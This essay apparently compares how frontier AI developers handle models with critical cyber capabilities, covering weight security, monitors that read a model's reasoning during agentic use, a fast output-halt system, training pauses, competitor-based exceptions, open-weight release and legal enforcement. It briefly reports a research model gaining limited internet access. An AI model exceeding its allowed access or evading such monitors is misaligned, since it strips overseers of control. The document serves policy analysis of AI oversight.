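OpenAI must protect a Critical model during development, so once it could not rule out that rating for Astra, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and could prompt staff to interrupt a dangerous action.

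On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

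In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Google's safety case supports a decision to release a model, whereas OpenAI's would support a decision to keep training one. This is an advance for models that may be dangerous inside the company. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

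OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different protections for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is fast enough to interrupt a network attack that takes hours, if someone notices the attack and gives the order.

Anthropic went further on release, although its main policy has no cyber threshold. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

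These steps are costly, but as with Mythos, Anthropic took them without a published rule, so outsiders can't tell how good the filters must become before the pause ends. Anthropic could publish the test it intends to use, such as the highest jailbreak severity it would tolerate on its own scale.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

Several companies may relax their safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. Google considers whether another company already offers a model at the same capability level with less effective safeguards, because its own release would then be less likely to add much risk. It can also accept weaker protection for its model weights if that matches how other companies protect similar models. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would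 announce the adjustment publicly.

A rival's equally capable model is not enough on its own to justify these exceptions. For example, Google could not easily cite Astra to justify one if OpenAI's safeguards work well. Google would have to show that attackers could already get the same help more easily elsewhere.

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 to take its competitors' behaviour into account. Its previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless rivals continue, those rivals will set the pace of development and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research.

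Under the current policy, Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

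That leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases but doesn't promise one. "Highly capable" also refers to models that can automate AI research, so the two commitments would not apply to a model that was exceptional only at hacking.

The case for these exceptions is that one company's restraint may change very little. If criminals can use an equally good model without filters, blocking them on Google's service mostly sends them elsewhere, and customers who use Google's model for cyber defense would still lose a useful tool.

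The case against them is that every company can make the same argument. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.5% if all five leading developers have strong safeguards. One poorly protected model raises it to 2%, and each additional one adds 0.1 percentage points:

| Poorly protected models | Chance of a catastrophic attack each year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
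| 5 | 2.4% |

With five poorly protected models, each company can truthfully say that the risk would fall by only 0.1 points if it alone improved its safeguards. If all five improved theirs, the risk would fall by 1.9 points. The five individual reductions add up to 0.5 points, so no company takes responsibility for the other 1.4.

The comparison also ignores how companies influence each other. Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. If he is right, one company's restraint affects other companies as well as attackers, which undermines part of Anthropic's own case for making its commitments depend on competitors.

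An exception is still reasonable when filters no longer protect anyone, but a company shouldn't be able to use it quietly. Anthropic has the most detailed controls on this exception. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in its decision to proceed, it must publish an analysis of those rivals and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Because both are part of Anthropic's own governance, an outside reviewer would be better placed to judge whether the comparison was fair.

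### When anyone can download the model

An open-weight model with Astra's abilities would let attackers avoid most of these safeguards, just as it would let scammers avoid usage rules.

Meta tests safeguards for an open release against attackers who can retrain the model. Its framework requires it to reduce a high-risk model's risk to "moderate or lower" before release. That would be very difficult if attackers could remove the safeguards, so the framework seems to prevent Meta from releasing a high-risk model's weights, even though it doesn't explicitly ban this. Google's framework is more permissive about security. Google can waive its recommended security level if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks, but it must still find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable.

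The release would also affect companies that keep their weights private. Google and OpenAI could cite the release as a reason to relax their safeguards. Anthropic's filters block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, so the filters would have less to block. Many jailbreaks would score lower on Anthropic's severity scale, because attackers would gain less from them.

Relaxing the filters would help defenders who can't easily run a large model themselves, but private services would still offer some protection. Many criminals prefer a cheap, convenient service to buying or renting expensive computers, and a company can learn about attacks by watching its own customers. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers used Claude through its service rather than running an open-weight model themselves.

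Developers should treat the period before an open-weight equivalent of their model appears as time to prepare. If vetted defenders get a model in September and anyone can download a similar one in March, the defenders have six months to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. That period could end early if the original model's weights are poorly protected.

### What the law can enforce

If a large developer fails to follow the framework it published under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company is following its framework. If a company promised filters that it never installed, the state would have a fairly clear case.

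The state would have a much harder case if the dispute were over a word such as "acceptable" or "sufficiently". A company could show that its managers followed the procedure and honestly judged the safeguards adequate. Google's framework allows it to consider a rival model's weaker protections when deciding whether to release its own. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Meta from replacing "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations".

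The document that contains a promise may also affect how enforceable it is. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The risk processes in its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet those requirements, cover released models but only some internal uses, mainly those where a model might evade human oversight. OpenAI's promise to safeguard every Critical model during development may therefore be harder to enforce than its promises about release. Anthropic's promises to delay if it has a clear lead are likewise in its voluntary policy, while its cyber tiers are in its compliance framework.

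The EU has stronger penalties. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

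The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. These powers apply to Meta too, although it refused to sign the Code. They let an outside body reject a company's judgment that a risk is acceptable, which SB 53 does not clearly allow. But a withdrawal order works much better for a model that runs only on the developer's servers than for one whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.
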